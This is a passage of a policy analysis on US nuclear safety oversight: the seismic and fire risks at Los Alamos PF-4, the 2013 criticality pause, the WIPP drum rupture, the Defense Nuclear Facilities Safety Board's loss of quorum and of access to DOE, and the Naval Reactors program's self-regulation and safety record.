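In January 2012 NNSA set out its case for keeping PF-4 open. The Department of Energy argued that safety analysts deliberately combine pessimistic assumptions, and that replacing some of them with moderate ones would cut the estimated dose from 2,100 rem to 17. Even in the worst case, it said, the average person within ten miles would receive about 4 rem, raising their lifetime risk of dying from cancer from 21 percent to 21.25 percent. An earthquake that strong would also kill and injure people directly, which would probably be the more urgent problem.

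This is a reasonable argument about average risk. But DOE sets its benchmark for the most exposed person, and the same document estimated that the accident could raise that person's cancer risk by 300 percent. The assumptions are pessimistic because nobody can test a plutonium fire in a damaged building.

NNSA also cited funding in its defence. At a public meeting in 2011, Don Cook, who ran the agency's weapons programs, said that reducing possible doses was not its only priority at Los Alamos. "I can't make a commitment to what Congress will appropriate," he added (Santa Fe Reporter, 2011).

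It is hard to say how much of the repair work happened because of the Board. DOE's field office had already ordered the stronger glovebox stands in 2008, with a three-year deadline, but the laboratory did not finish them until 2015. The data behind the structural repairs came from an earthquake study that the laboratory updates about every ten years. In 2025 the Board's staff credited Recommendation 2009-2 with the structural changes, but their 2012 report had traced them to the new earthquake data. The recommendation probably made DOE act faster on fire hazards, and it clearly led DOE to commit to earthquake-resistant ventilation.

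The Board recommended active confinement across the weapons complex in 2004, and DOE promised a study of PF-4's ventilation by December 2006. Just over two years after that deadline, the Board was still waiting for the study (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2009). *Nuclear Weapons Lab Underestimates Risk of Radiation Leak, Study Finds*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that in 2012 the Board's chairman, Peter Winokur, told the group in written answers that he expected the ventilation and fire upgrades to take until 2020.

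In January 2017, more than seven years after issuing the recommendation, the Board closed it because the Department of Energy's plan no longer matched the state of the building. In its letter to the department, the Board acknowledged numerous upgrades but said that significant questions remained about using PF-4 for the long term. An earthquake analysis that NNSA had promised in 2012 was still unfinished.

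DOE repeated its commitment to active confinement in 2020 but abandoned it in March 2022, because the work would go far beyond the upgrades it had planned. It would instead rely on passive confinement and replace ventilation parts as they aged. Because the recommendation was closed, DOE could make this change in a letter to the Board, without formally rejecting the recommendation. The Board held a public hearing that November, but DOE did not change its decision.

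### The 2013 pause

The pause over criticality safety came after eight years of warnings, many of them from inside DOE. In 2005 NNSA found that the laboratory's criticality program did not meet its requirements. The laboratory wrote an improvement plan the next year but never completed it. In August 2011 technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph. Placing the rods that close together could have started a chain reaction. In 2012 a group of DOE experts warned that the laboratory was losing its criticality specialists.

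When the Board's staff reviewed the program in May 2013, the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. It had calculated that it needed 17. In their report for the Board, *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Kupferer and McComb (2013) found that 110 of PF-4's 419 operations with fissile material had no proper criticality evaluation. Operators typically worked without written procedures in front of them.

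During the visit the Board's staff noticed a container of fissile material in part of a glovebox where the rules allowed none. The laboratory evacuated the room and then paused work there, although some production managers argued that no violation had occurred. Further checks turned up more problems. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 21, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013) states that the field office asked the laboratory how it would deal with the findings of the Board's staff and the DOE experts. On June 27 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused program work throughout PF-4.

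McMillan gave the order, but it seems he needed persuading. Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, told the Center for Public Integrity that four federal safety experts had warned her about the shortage of specialists. She telephoned McMillan and urged him to shut the facility. He was reluctant, she said, because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but he agreed during the call. McMillan declined to be interviewed, so this is only Miller's account. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013) attributes the pause to the reviews then under way, which is compatible with her account.

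The Board was therefore only one cause of the pause. Of the 15 criticality violations at PF-4 in the first half of 2013, laboratory staff found nine, the field office five and the Board's staff one. That one led to the closure of the first room. The decision to close the rest followed a call from the head of the agency that paid the laboratory, and no Board member had comparable influence. Under the laboratory's own criticality program, stopping work was already the only safe course if procedures or controls were inadequate, but nobody had applied this rule to the whole building.

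McMillan expected the pause to last less than a year. Work resumed in stages, and about two-thirds of it was under way again by July 2014 (Jacobson, 2014, *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4 Work*). That month DOE told the Board that the criticality program was improving but still "inadequate" (Jacobson, 2014, *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls*). The most important weapons work stopped for roughly four years. By 2017 the laboratory had missed 29 planned tests of pits from the stockpile, and its attempts to restart pit production had not got beyond practice runs.

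### The drum that burst

On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's repository in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The drum held nitrate salts from old plutonium processing, which workers had mixed with a wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. Nitrates feed combustion, and the mixture heated until the drum broke open. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, and about 20 workers took in traces of it. The repository did not bury waste again until January 2017.

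Eight months earlier, in June 2013, the Board's staff visited Area G, the laboratory's main waste site, to examine how workers sorted and repackaged waste, according to Davis and Verhaagen (2013), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 14, 2013*. The Board's site representatives also reported that month that Area G was still using a safety basis from 2003 because the laboratory had never put into effect a replacement approved in 2012. Workers packed the drum that December in another part of the laboratory.

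The June visit reviewed operating discipline, which is largely about whether people follow their procedures. But the procedure itself was wrong because it called for an organic absorbent when the salts needed a mineral one, and an overseer would have had to check the chemistry to notice the error.

Other overseers with stronger legal powers also missed the danger, including New Mexico's environment department, which issues hazardous waste permits to both the laboratory and the repository. The department could penalise DOE afterwards, and DOE agreed to a settlement worth more than $70 million. The Board could only ask for information. It did so in July 2016 about similar badly treated waste at a commercial site, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *2016 Annual Report to Congress*.

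### More pits and a new safety analysis

Congress has since required DOE to make more pits, and DOE is equipping PF-4 to produce at least 30 a year. The laboratory completed the first production pit for the W87-1 warhead in October 2024. In May 2025 its contractor, Triad, began moving PF-4 to round-the-clock operation, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Los Alamos plutonium facility moves into 24/7 operations, DNFSB reports* (2025). The pressure comes from the top of the department, where Deputy Secretary James Danly doubted in a letter that NNSA could consistently deliver what the weapons program needed, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Deputy Secretary ‘Concerned,’ Orders Plutonium Special Study in Letter to NNSA*.

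DOE has also accepted more risk for other work at PF-4, the repackaging of a large amount of plutonium-238 that it plans to bring from Idaho. The laboratory calculated very high public doses for certain earthquake accidents during this work, and the existing safety controls could not reduce those doses. DOE headquarters formally accepted the risk on the understanding that the laboratory would watch combustible material more closely.

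After the laboratory gave up on active confinement, it needed another way to get the dose below 25 rem. Its draft safety analysis of April 2024 started with a dose of 257 rem from a fire after an earthquake and reduced it to about 7 rem, partly by assuming that the sprinklers would survive the earthquake and cool the fire. The Board responded on October 10, 2025, with a letter and staff report that the Department of Energy has put online.

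The staff's main complaint was that the low figure depended on a long chain of computer models. At the Livermore laboratory's plutonium building, analysts can assume that working fans and filters let through two millionths of the airborne plutonium. For PF-4's main floor, the Los Alamos analysts had to calculate how much would drift through doors and cracks, and their results ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percent. They assumed that the sprinklers would rapidly shrink a fire, although safety analysts normally assume only that sprinklers stop a fire from growing. The result also depended on how much furniture and paper was in each room, but the formal safety requirements did not limit those amounts.

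The laboratory's analysts defended their work, saying that the sprinklers would still work if the largest cluster of combustible items tripled in size. They also said they had assumed the plutonium was already airborne when the fire began, which exaggerates the danger. The Board's staff accepted some of these points and judged that the overall strategy had adequate controls. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reads the report as finding that DOE puts production upgrades ahead of safety. The staff's wording was milder, blaming delays on inconsistent funding and other causes and urging DOE to give the safety projects priority.

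Some of those delays affect the sprinklers. PF-4 shares its water supply with ordinary buildings whose pipes could break in an earthquake. Until the laboratory separates the two supplies, workers would have to go outside after an earthquake and close valves by hand. Funding problems have also held up a new diesel generator, extra earthquake-resistant fans and a replacement for an obsolete backup power unit, though much of the equipment for that replacement is already on site.

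The Board's advice did lead to some changes. Its staff pointed out that the leakage estimate depended on how quickly people could leave the building, and therefore on the emergency lights. The laboratory bought lights that could withstand an earthquake and had installed more than half of them by August 2025. DOE's field office adopted almost half of the staff's comments on the draft analysis. In August it sent Triad its own formal comments and asked for a corrected version by December, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 15, 2025* (2025).

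The Board still lacked a quorum in October 2025, so it asked DOE for briefings instead of making a formal recommendation. The first is due by October 10, 2026, with another every year until the listed safety projects are complete.

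## How the Board lost members and access, 2018 to 2026

In October 2025, when the Board asked for yearly briefings on PF-4, it had two members, and one was about to leave. Over the next nine months, DOE shut the Board's staff out of meetings, reports and databases they had used for years. The two agencies had fought over access before, in 2018.

### Order 140.1

From 1996, DOE staff followed a manual for dealing with the Board that the two agencies had originally written together. In May 2018, DOE replaced it with Order 140.1, which DOE wrote alone, partly because it considered the order an internal document. Dan Brouillette, then deputy secretary, told a Board hearing that August that the manual had blurred the line between DOE, which owns and regulates the plants, and the outsiders who advise it.

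Congressional committees asked GAO to review the order. In GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the auditors identified several conflicts with the Board's statute as it stood in 2018:

- The statute promised the Board such access "as the Board considers necessary". The order dropped those words, which left DOE to decide what was necessary.
- The order let DOE withhold "predecisional" documents, meaning those that officials write before they reach a decision. The statute had no such exception.
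- The order exempted facilities where an accident could do significant harm only in the immediate area. The statute covered defense nuclear facilities whatever their hazard category.

The order also defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which took workers out of the Board's remit. DOE had a textual argument for this, because the statute referred to "public health and safety" without defining the public. But DOE's reports to Congress had discussed the Board's work on worker safety from 1992 to 2015, and DOE had accepted at least seven recommendations on the subject. An agency may change its reading of a law if it explains why. DOE's lawyers had drafted an opinion but never finalised it, and GAO found that the draft did not explain the change.

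The order affected the Board's access at Pantex, where NNSA experts study whether technicians can work on a nuclear explosive without causing an accident. The Board's staff had sat in on the experts' deliberations since 1993. In spring 2018 NNSA shut the staff out, saying the meetings were deliberative. It readmitted them in April 2020, on a trial basis and only as observers.

### A new law and a written agreement

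Congress took the Board's side in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act strengthened the Board's access, confirmed that the Board could see deliberative information, and added worker safety to its mission. It also required a report every six months on refusals of access. The first, DNFSB's *Report to Congress* (2020), listed one refusal, over the Pantex deliberations.

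DOE issued a replacement, Order 140.1A, in June 2020. Congress had directed DOE to work with the Board on the Board's concerns, but DOE drafted the text alone and then asked the Board to comment. The Board's chairman replied that the draft would settle the legal objections.

GAO was less confident and warned that DOE could use the need-to-know exception to withdraw access that the Board's staff had always had. It recommended a written agreement on what the exception meant. DOE accepted this recommendation but rejected a second one, to better train the people who would apply the new order.

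*After Turf Wars, DNFSB, DOE Working on Info-Sharing Accord* (Leone, 2020) reported that a joint working group was supposed to finish the agreement by February 2021. The agencies signed it a year late, in February 2022, and added a supplement that June. The two documents covered, among other things, the Board's access to site databases, NNSA's safety meetings and drafts of DOE's safety directives. Relations had improved by then. *DOE Didn’t Say ‘No’ to DNFSB in 2021, MOU Still in Works* (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2022) reported that DOE refused no requests in 2021.

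### Down to one member

The Board last had all five members in 2017. A resignation in October 2023 left it without a quorum for the first time, and it didn't regain one until July 2024. It lost its quorum again at the end of January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. That left Thomas Summers, who became acting chairman, and Patricia Lee. Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025, and Lee has been the only member since.

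Congress had helped to cause this. Before 2019, members could stay on after their terms expired. The same act that protected the Board's access ended this practice, except when a member's departure "would result in the loss of a quorum". The exception did not cover Summers because the Board was down to two members and already lacked a quorum, so he had to leave. If the Senate had confirmed a third member before October, he could have stayed.

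The rule probably did not force Connery to leave. Her departure left the Board without a quorum, so the exception would have allowed her to stay after her term.

Replacements arrive slowly. Summers and Lee each waited roughly two years between the first call from the White House and Senate confirmation, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A member's five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat ends, even if the seat is empty, so Lee, who took office nearly two years into her term, had about three years left. She cannot serve a second term, because the law allows one only for members confirmed more than two years into their first.

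The president has 180 days after a term expires to nominate a successor. If he misses that deadline, he must explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee then and every 90 days afterward, but the law attaches no other consequence. For Summers's seat, the 180 days ended in April 2026. According to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future* (2025), Summers was fairly hopeful when he left because administration staff had given him encouraging signs. In July 2026, Lee was still the Board's only member. Her term ends in October 2027, according to American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). If the White House had approached two candidates on the day Summers left and seating them had taken the usual two years, they would have joined the Board just as Lee's term ended.

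### What one member can still do

When the board lacks a quorum, the statute lets the chair make recommendations and open investigations for one year, after notifying Congress, if another member agrees. This arrangement requires two members, so it stopped working when Summers left. It would have expired in January 2026 anyway.

In principle, Summers and Lee could have used it to send DOE a formal recommendation on PF-4. But by October 10, 2025, when they wrote about PF-4, it was too late, because DOE gets 30 days to comment on a draft and Summers had eight days left on the Board.

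Without a recommendation, the Secretary no longer has to publicly accept or reject the Board's advice. Board officials told GAO in 2025 that the Board would also be unable to hold hearings, but the statute is less clear. In the version DNFSB publishes, fewer than three members "may hold hearings", although a single member seems to need the Board's authorisation first.

The staff still inspect the sites and write to DOE about what they find. Before he left, Summers also delegated to senior officials the power to set reporting requirements. In a letter the day before his departure, DNFSB (2025) listed 13 reports, briefings and other items that DOE still owed, some not yet due. DOE was cooperating at least in part. It had given two of the briefings in September and sent an assessment of on-site transport five months late.

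DOE officials had told GAO earlier that year that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to the Board, some DOE career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer its requests. The law ties access to what "the Board" considers necessary, and a Board that cannot vote arguably cannot make that judgment. But the law also gives each member "full access to all information" relating to the Board's functions, without mentioning a quorum. The Board's staff had requested documents on its behalf for three decades, and DOE had rarely objected.

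### From no denials to eight

The Board's half-yearly reports to Congress show how quickly its access deteriorated.

| Date of report | Explicit denials | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | None | None |
| January 6, 2026 | None | Five items, mostly late or missing responses |
| July 10, 2026 | Eight | 17 items that the Board treats as denied because DOE has not answered |

DNFSB's *Denials of Information* (2025) was a few lines long. In the January report, which the Department of Energy (DOE) has put online, the Board still thanked DOE for its professionalism. In the third report, DNFSB (2026), Lee told Congress that the Board's access problems were "the most significant in its history".

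The rise to eight somewhat overstates how much DOE refused outright. NNSA stopped the Board's staff from joining a regular call where its sites share safety lessons, but sent them the slides. It cut off two sets of reports and schedules from its Nevada office, then resumed them with parts blacked out. But it completely withdrew the weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and access to planning meetings on repairs and upgrades, which the Board's staff had attended for ten years.

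Whether the 17 other items count as denials depends more on the Board's judgment. The Board had reported some of the same delays in January without calling them denials, and events had made two of them moot. All of this comes from the Board's account. The Secretary did not reply to its April 29 letter asking him to grant the requests or formally refuse them.

DOE also missed five of the Board's binding reporting requirements between January and June 2026 without explanation. One was for a yearly report on safety improvements at the Savannah River tritium facilities, which the Board had asked for after DOE rejected its recommendation there. Another was for DOE's response to an investigation at Pantex, in which the Board had found 19 ways to improve safety. Workers there had complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly.

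### Testers, schedules and exemptions

When technicians at Pantex assemble, take apart or refurbish nuclear explosives, they use electrical testers to confirm that certain safety components work. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into the explosive, so the plant's safety basis relies on a program to keep the testers safe. The Board's staff began a review and asked for 33 documents. NNSA supported two meetings, at Pantex in January 2026 and with Sandia National Laboratories in February.

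On March 11 NNSA paused its help while it considered whether the review fell within the Board's legal authority. Four months later it had not announced a conclusion, and the staff could not finish the review. The Board therefore lists its request about the testers as unanswered rather than among the eight explicit denials. The distinction makes little difference to the plant's safety, though an open-ended pause is arguably worse than a refusal because the Board has no stated reasons to dispute.

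NNSA was more direct in withholding its schedule of subcritical experiments in Nevada. In these experiments, scientists use explosives to study how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A council of NNSA and contractor staff plans the experiments and publishes a schedule internally twice a year. The Board's staff received the schedules until February 2025 and asked for the latest one in spring 2026. NNSA refused on June 2, saying the schedule went beyond the Board's "specific mission and operational focus".

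NNSA withheld the whole schedule and barred the Board's staff from the council's meetings. Some of the schedule may well concern weapons research outside the Board's role, but NNSA could have removed those parts, as it did with the other Nevada documents. Without the schedule, the Board's engineers may learn of a hazardous experiment too late to examine the preparations.

In a third case, the Board wanted the technical reviews behind decisions NNSA had already made. NNSA's safety official had approved permanent exemptions from DOE's safety basis rules for two projects at Pantex: a high-security area called Zone 4 and a new staging facility for nuclear material. NNSA replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". Privacy is a weak reason to withhold engineering reviews from a safety adviser after an exemption has been approved, though officials may reasonably want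 it while they are still deciding. The statute also has no exception for internal documents.

### The March memorandum

Several of these refusals followed a March 10, 2026, memorandum to DOE's field managers, signed by James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office. McConnell and Sosson told managers to cooperate with the Board within its legal authority. If managers thought a request might fall outside that authority, or were unsure, they were to withhold the information and pass the request to headquarters and the lawyers. The memorandum would override any conflicting DOE orders until DOE rewrote them.

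The dispute predated the memorandum, since NNSA had already withdrawn some access in January and February. The memorandum then gave field staff a reason to refuse access when in doubt. The Board's acting general counsel sent DOE's lawyers a legal reply on March 18 and asked for a meeting. The Board published the reply and the memorandum together in April (DNFSB, 2026). The two documents differ mainly on jurisdiction, drafts and weapons information.

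McConnell and Sosson argued that the Board may look only at defense nuclear facilities, and that DOE may refuse requests about anything else. They were right about the Board's remit, which Congress defined in some detail. But the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires DOE to provide the access that "the Board considers necessary" for its work. The Board argues that it therefore decides what access is necessary. DOE had tried to take over that decision in 2018, and Congress had responded by strengthening the Board's rights.

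DOE's best reply is the need-to-know exception, which covers anyone who "does not need such access" for their duties. If DOE decides what an inspector's duties require, it can refuse almost any request. That reading is probably wrong, because it would give the Board's own judgment of what it needs almost no effect. But the wording is vague enough to dispute, as GAO had warned.

The division between nuclear and non-nuclear facilities is also a poor guide to what an inspector needs to know. The sprinklers at PF-4, for example, depend on pipes in non-nuclear buildings, and an inspector who received only the "nuclear" parts of a report might miss this.

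McConnell and Sosson said that the Board may review only standards that currently apply, and told field offices not to share drafts or executive deliberations. The statute does mention "applicable" orders and regulations, and a draft does not yet apply to anyone. But the law also forbids the Board to publish protected material it receives from DOE, "including deliberative process information" (PolicyRisk, *The Public Health and Welfare*). Congress would have had little reason to ban the Board from publishing such information if DOE never had to provide it. The ban also addresses DOE's legitimate concern that officials may write less frankly if outsiders can read their drafts. In Order 140.1A and the 2022 agreement, DOE had accepted the Board's right to deliberative information.

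McConnell and Sosson also appealed to executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. This argument might work better against Congress or the press, because the Board is itself part of the executive branch and a document that DOE sends to it stays within that branch.

On weapons information, they relied on the sentence that excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. They did not quote the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any weapons information "necessary to carry out the functions of the Board". The Board says it does not review how scientists design a warhead but does review the work of taking one apart. It cites a congressional report from the early 1990s whose drafters expected the Secretary to supply weapons information when that work required it.

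The electrical testers are a hard case for this argument. They are part of the safety basis for the building where people work on the warhead. They also check parts of the weapon, which is close to the excluded subject, so a review could drift from the safety of the plant to the safety of the warhead. DOE could reasonably ask the Board to limit its questions, but the exclusion does not justify stopping the review altogether.

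The Board's case is stronger than DOE's in all three arguments, though DOE has never published a full defence of its position. The Board still has not regained its access.

### New rules and a Nevada exemption

DOE was rewriting its nuclear safety rules during the same period, and the ban on sharing drafts kept the Board from commenting while they were still easy to change. DOE also stopped using its established system for comments on draft directives, which had also let its own safety experts object.

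The Board had wanted different changes. In response to the Board's Recommendation 2020-1, DOE had agreed to issue a new order on how contractors prepare and maintain a safety basis. Experts from industry, DOE and the Board helped to draft it. DOE first promised the order for December 2024, then for March 2025. In May 2025 it told the Board that it could not give a date until it understood how the department's reorganisation would affect the work. DOE had still not issued the order in July 2026.

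The Board's staff asked for a memorandum from the Secretary on removing ALARA from all DOE directives and regulations. ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is the principle that employers must reduce radiation doses below the legal limit wherever they reasonably can. Dropping it would not by itself raise the limit, but it would remove much of the pressure to stay well under it. The staff also asked for the draft revision of DOE's radiation protection rule and a list of regulations that DOE might allow to expire. DOE supplied none of these, and in May 2026 it issued a rule that added expiry provisions to several of its regulations.

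The Board also lost its chance to comment before a decision on fire safety at PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada that NNSA uses for subcritical experiments. NNSA's leaders were considering an exemption from DOE rules on automatic fire suppression, escape from fire and underground facilities. Fire is especially dangerous underground because smoke and people have few ways out. NNSA's own experts had compared the alternatives and concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

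The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the plan with NNSA, and during that time NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption. Congress had given the Board the job of advising on new facilities early, but in this case it could only object after the approval. The Board could not have blocked the decision, and the conditions may reduce the risk.

### The public reports stop

By July 23, 2026, the Board had also stopped publicly posting its inspectors' weekly reports, its monthly site reports and other technical documents while it worked with DOE on a "document sensitivity review process", according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). The Board presented this as temporary, and some of the documents may contain details an attacker could use. It still posted its July report to Congress, including the list of denials.

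The weekly reports had been one of the few ways outsiders could follow events inside the weapons plants. Much of what the public knows about the 2013 pause at Los Alamos comes from them. They also gave the Board some influence even without a quorum, because DOE managers knew that reporters, local groups and congressional staff would read about a problem within weeks.

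## Naval Reactors: a program that regulates itself

When Congress created the Board, it excluded the reactors that power American warships from the Board's oversight. A single organisation, Naval Reactors, designs them, oversees their construction, trains their operators, writes the safety rules and judges compliance with them. It regulates itself more completely than the weapons plants do, yet its safety record is far better. It is probably the first example someone would cite to argue that a government can supervise its own dangerous work.

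Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, count 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships in operation at the end of 2025. The carriers have two reactors each and the other vessels have one, for a total of 96 reactors, about as many as in all US commercial nuclear power plants combined.

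### One director, two departments

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer, took charge of the naval reactor program in the late 1940s and ran it for more than 30 years. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could request something in one role and approve it in the other. He retired on January 31, 1982. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which preserved the dual role for Rickover's successors.

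The order, which the U.S. Code reproduces, puts one person in charge of the program in both the Navy and DOE. The director needs technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and the president's approval. The term is eight years, whereas most military postings last two or three. The Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end or extend it only if both agree. One director, Admiral John Richardson, left in 2015 after less than three years to become head of the Navy.

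A president can normally revoke a predecessor's executive order, but in 1984 Congress declared that this one's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law". When Congress created NNSA in 1999, it made the program's director one of the agency's deputy administrators, but under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* the order prevails over most of the law governing NNSA. In December 2025 Congress enacted the 1984 sentence again, among the laws on the armed forces, as the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) records.

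GAO (1991), a review of the program's laboratories and training reactors, reported that under the order Naval Reactors sets and enforces its own standards for the environment and for the safety and health of workers, reactor operators and the public. It is exempt from review by the NRC and the Board. Environmental agencies inspect its handling of chemicals, but no outside agency has comparable power over the safety of its reactors. New York State inspectors visited two of its sites 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990 and found nothing reportable. Pennsylvania cited the Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, in July 1990 because old waste had polluted the groundwater.

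Naval Reactors acts as a regulator for the rest of the Navy. Fleet commanders operate the ships day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets, and a captain who wants to sail cannot waive them. Naval Reactors has no such regulator above it, even though it chooses the designs, spends the money and has to deliver working reactors on time.

### Rickover's methods

Rickover's central idea was that the engineers in charge of equipment should be responsible for its safety and should not pass that duty to a separate safety department. Most of his methods made those engineers well informed and hard to ignore.

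Naval Reactors controls each reactor from initial research to disposal, so its engineers must deal with the consequences of their decisions for decades. By the end of 2025, the program had cut 145 defueled reactor compartments out of old ships and sent them to Hanford for burial.

Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, often harshly, and later directors continued the interviews. The program also requires long training. GAO found that a contractor's shift supervisor at one of the program's training reactors needed a technical degree followed by at least five years of preparation, with written and oral examinations. The NRC required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training for a shift supervisor at a commercial plant.

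Headquarters also posts its own representatives full time at each shipyard. They report to the director, not to the shipyard's managers, so local managers cannot filter bad news. The laboratories have similar field offices, which carried out 919 formal audits of environment, health and safety between January 1988 and December 1990. At the Knolls laboratory in New York, field staff watched two training reactors for three hours every week, sometimes unannounced, and for 36 hours without a break once a quarter.

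The designs are conservative. Rickover tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the Navy's second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but it leaked, and he replaced it with one cooled by pressurised water, like those in the rest of the fleet. Engineers build the fuel to withstand combat and keep its radioactive products sealed inside. Mueller and colleagues state that the fuel's protective metal corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year in seawater. The Navy's military and safety needs largely coincide here, since a fragile reactor would be useless in battle and a leaking one would irradiate a crew who cannot leave.

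Perhaps the program's most distinctive method is the compulsory reporting of trivial faults. By July 1990, the nine training reactors on land had produced over 12,000 incident reports in 247 reactor-years of operation, or nearly one a week for each reactor. In one case, a worker entered a reactor compartment wearing his main radiation meter but not his second. In another, a student pulled out the wrong fuses and the reactor shut down automatically. Each report stayed open until the contractor had dealt with the cause. Managers hoped that attention to small mistakes would prevent large ones, and they could also tell from the steady flow of reports whether people were still paying attention.

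### Advice from the civil regulator

Naval Reactors has long asked civilian experts to review its designs, although the law does not require it. The AEC's regulatory staff or its expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examined the early training reactors. The NRC later reviewed new designs and major modifications.

These reviews had some effect. The NRC once objected that a training reactor might release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications in response. In another case, a reactor in Idaho did not meet the civilian siting standard because a hypothetical severe accident would have exposed people at the site boundary to more than the permitted dose. The NRC accepted this, concluding that the reactor met the purpose of the rule because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good enough.

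Naval Reactors also learns from civilian mistakes. Between January 1988 and August 1990 the Bettis laboratory checked 360 NRC documents about faulty or unreliable equipment and found that 30 applied to its own reactors.

An NRC official told GAO that Naval Reactors kept up an active dialogue with his agency. But the program decided what to submit, and GAO reported that it had acted on "certain comments". The NRC had no licence to withhold if Naval Reactors ignored the others. It had even less power over Naval Reactors than the Board has over the weapons plants, because the Secretary of Energy must at least answer the Board in public.

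### The safety record

Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident, which it defines as damage to the fuel. Most of the evidence for this comes from the program itself.

| Measure | Figure | Main source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | None in over 5,500 reactor-years by 2003 | Program's operating record | GAO read over 1,700 incident reports from training reactors, up to 1990 |
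| Worker doses | Nobody above 5 rem in a year since 1967, or above 2 rem since 1984 | Program's dose records, up to 1991 | GAO examined a sample of 153 workers' records |
| Long-lived gamma radioactivity released within 12 miles of shore | Under 0.002 curie in every year since 1971 | Mueller and colleagues | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) harbour surveys, most recently reported in 2005, and state monitoring |
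| The same, farther out to sea | At most 0.4 curie a year since 1973 | Mueller and colleagues | None named |
| Highest estimated yearly dose to a member of the public from shipyard work | Under 1 millirem for each type of release | Mueller and colleagues, using an EPA computer program for the airborne releases | None named |

Roughly 100 reactors have been in service since 2003, so the total is probably now above 7,500 reactor-years. The releases are tiny. The program compares 0.002 curie with the natural radioactivity in the top inch of half an acre of soil. In 2025 the Navy took 1,306 sediment samples from 11 harbour areas and found no detectable cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance its reactors might leave there.

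The headline figure for releases omits tritium and carbon-14, which give off mainly weak beta radiation. Mueller and colleagues report these separately, at under 200 curies of tritium and under 100 curies of carbon-14 a year across the whole program. They say that the tritium is less than a single commercial nuclear power station releases, and that nearly all of it goes into the ocean more than 12 miles from shore. The omission is defensible, but the summary does not mention it.

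All three authors work for Naval Reactors, and its director, Admiral W. J. Houston, approved their report. The same is true of the two latest yearly reports on workers' doses. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) covers the fleet and shipyards, and *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) covers the laboratories and training sites. A DOE laboratory checks some of the Navy's harbour samples every year, but DOE is one of the program's two parent departments. Surveys by the EPA and the states have agreed with the Navy's results, but the EPA's last reports are more than 20 years old.

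### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

A nuclear ship can be lost without a reactor accident. On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater spray onto electrical equipment. The reactor's safety systems then shut it down, and the submarine lost the power it needed to drive itself to the surface. Ice may have blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Experts still disagree about the sequence of events.

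If the Navy's account is right, the reactor itself operated safely, but its shutdown helped sink the ship. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster. The episode does not count against the program's accident-free record, which covers only damage to reactors and their fuel.

Two months after the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification program for the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. A different part of the Navy runs SUBSAFE, but the program borrowed ideas from Naval Reactors. Builders must have written proof that each critical part has the right material and workmanship and has been properly tested, and auditors check that proof. The Navy restricted how deep existing submarines could go and how they could manoeuvre until they were certified.

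Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. This record is strong evidence for SUBSAFE, though submarines also improved in other ways during those years.

The Navy has returned to both wrecks several times, most recently in 1998, to look for leaks. It found a little cobalt-60 in the sediment, from the reactors' cooling systems, but no sign that radioactive material had escaped from the fuel. It also found no plutonium leaking from the two nuclear torpedoes that the *Scorpion* had carried.

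### The comparison with NASA

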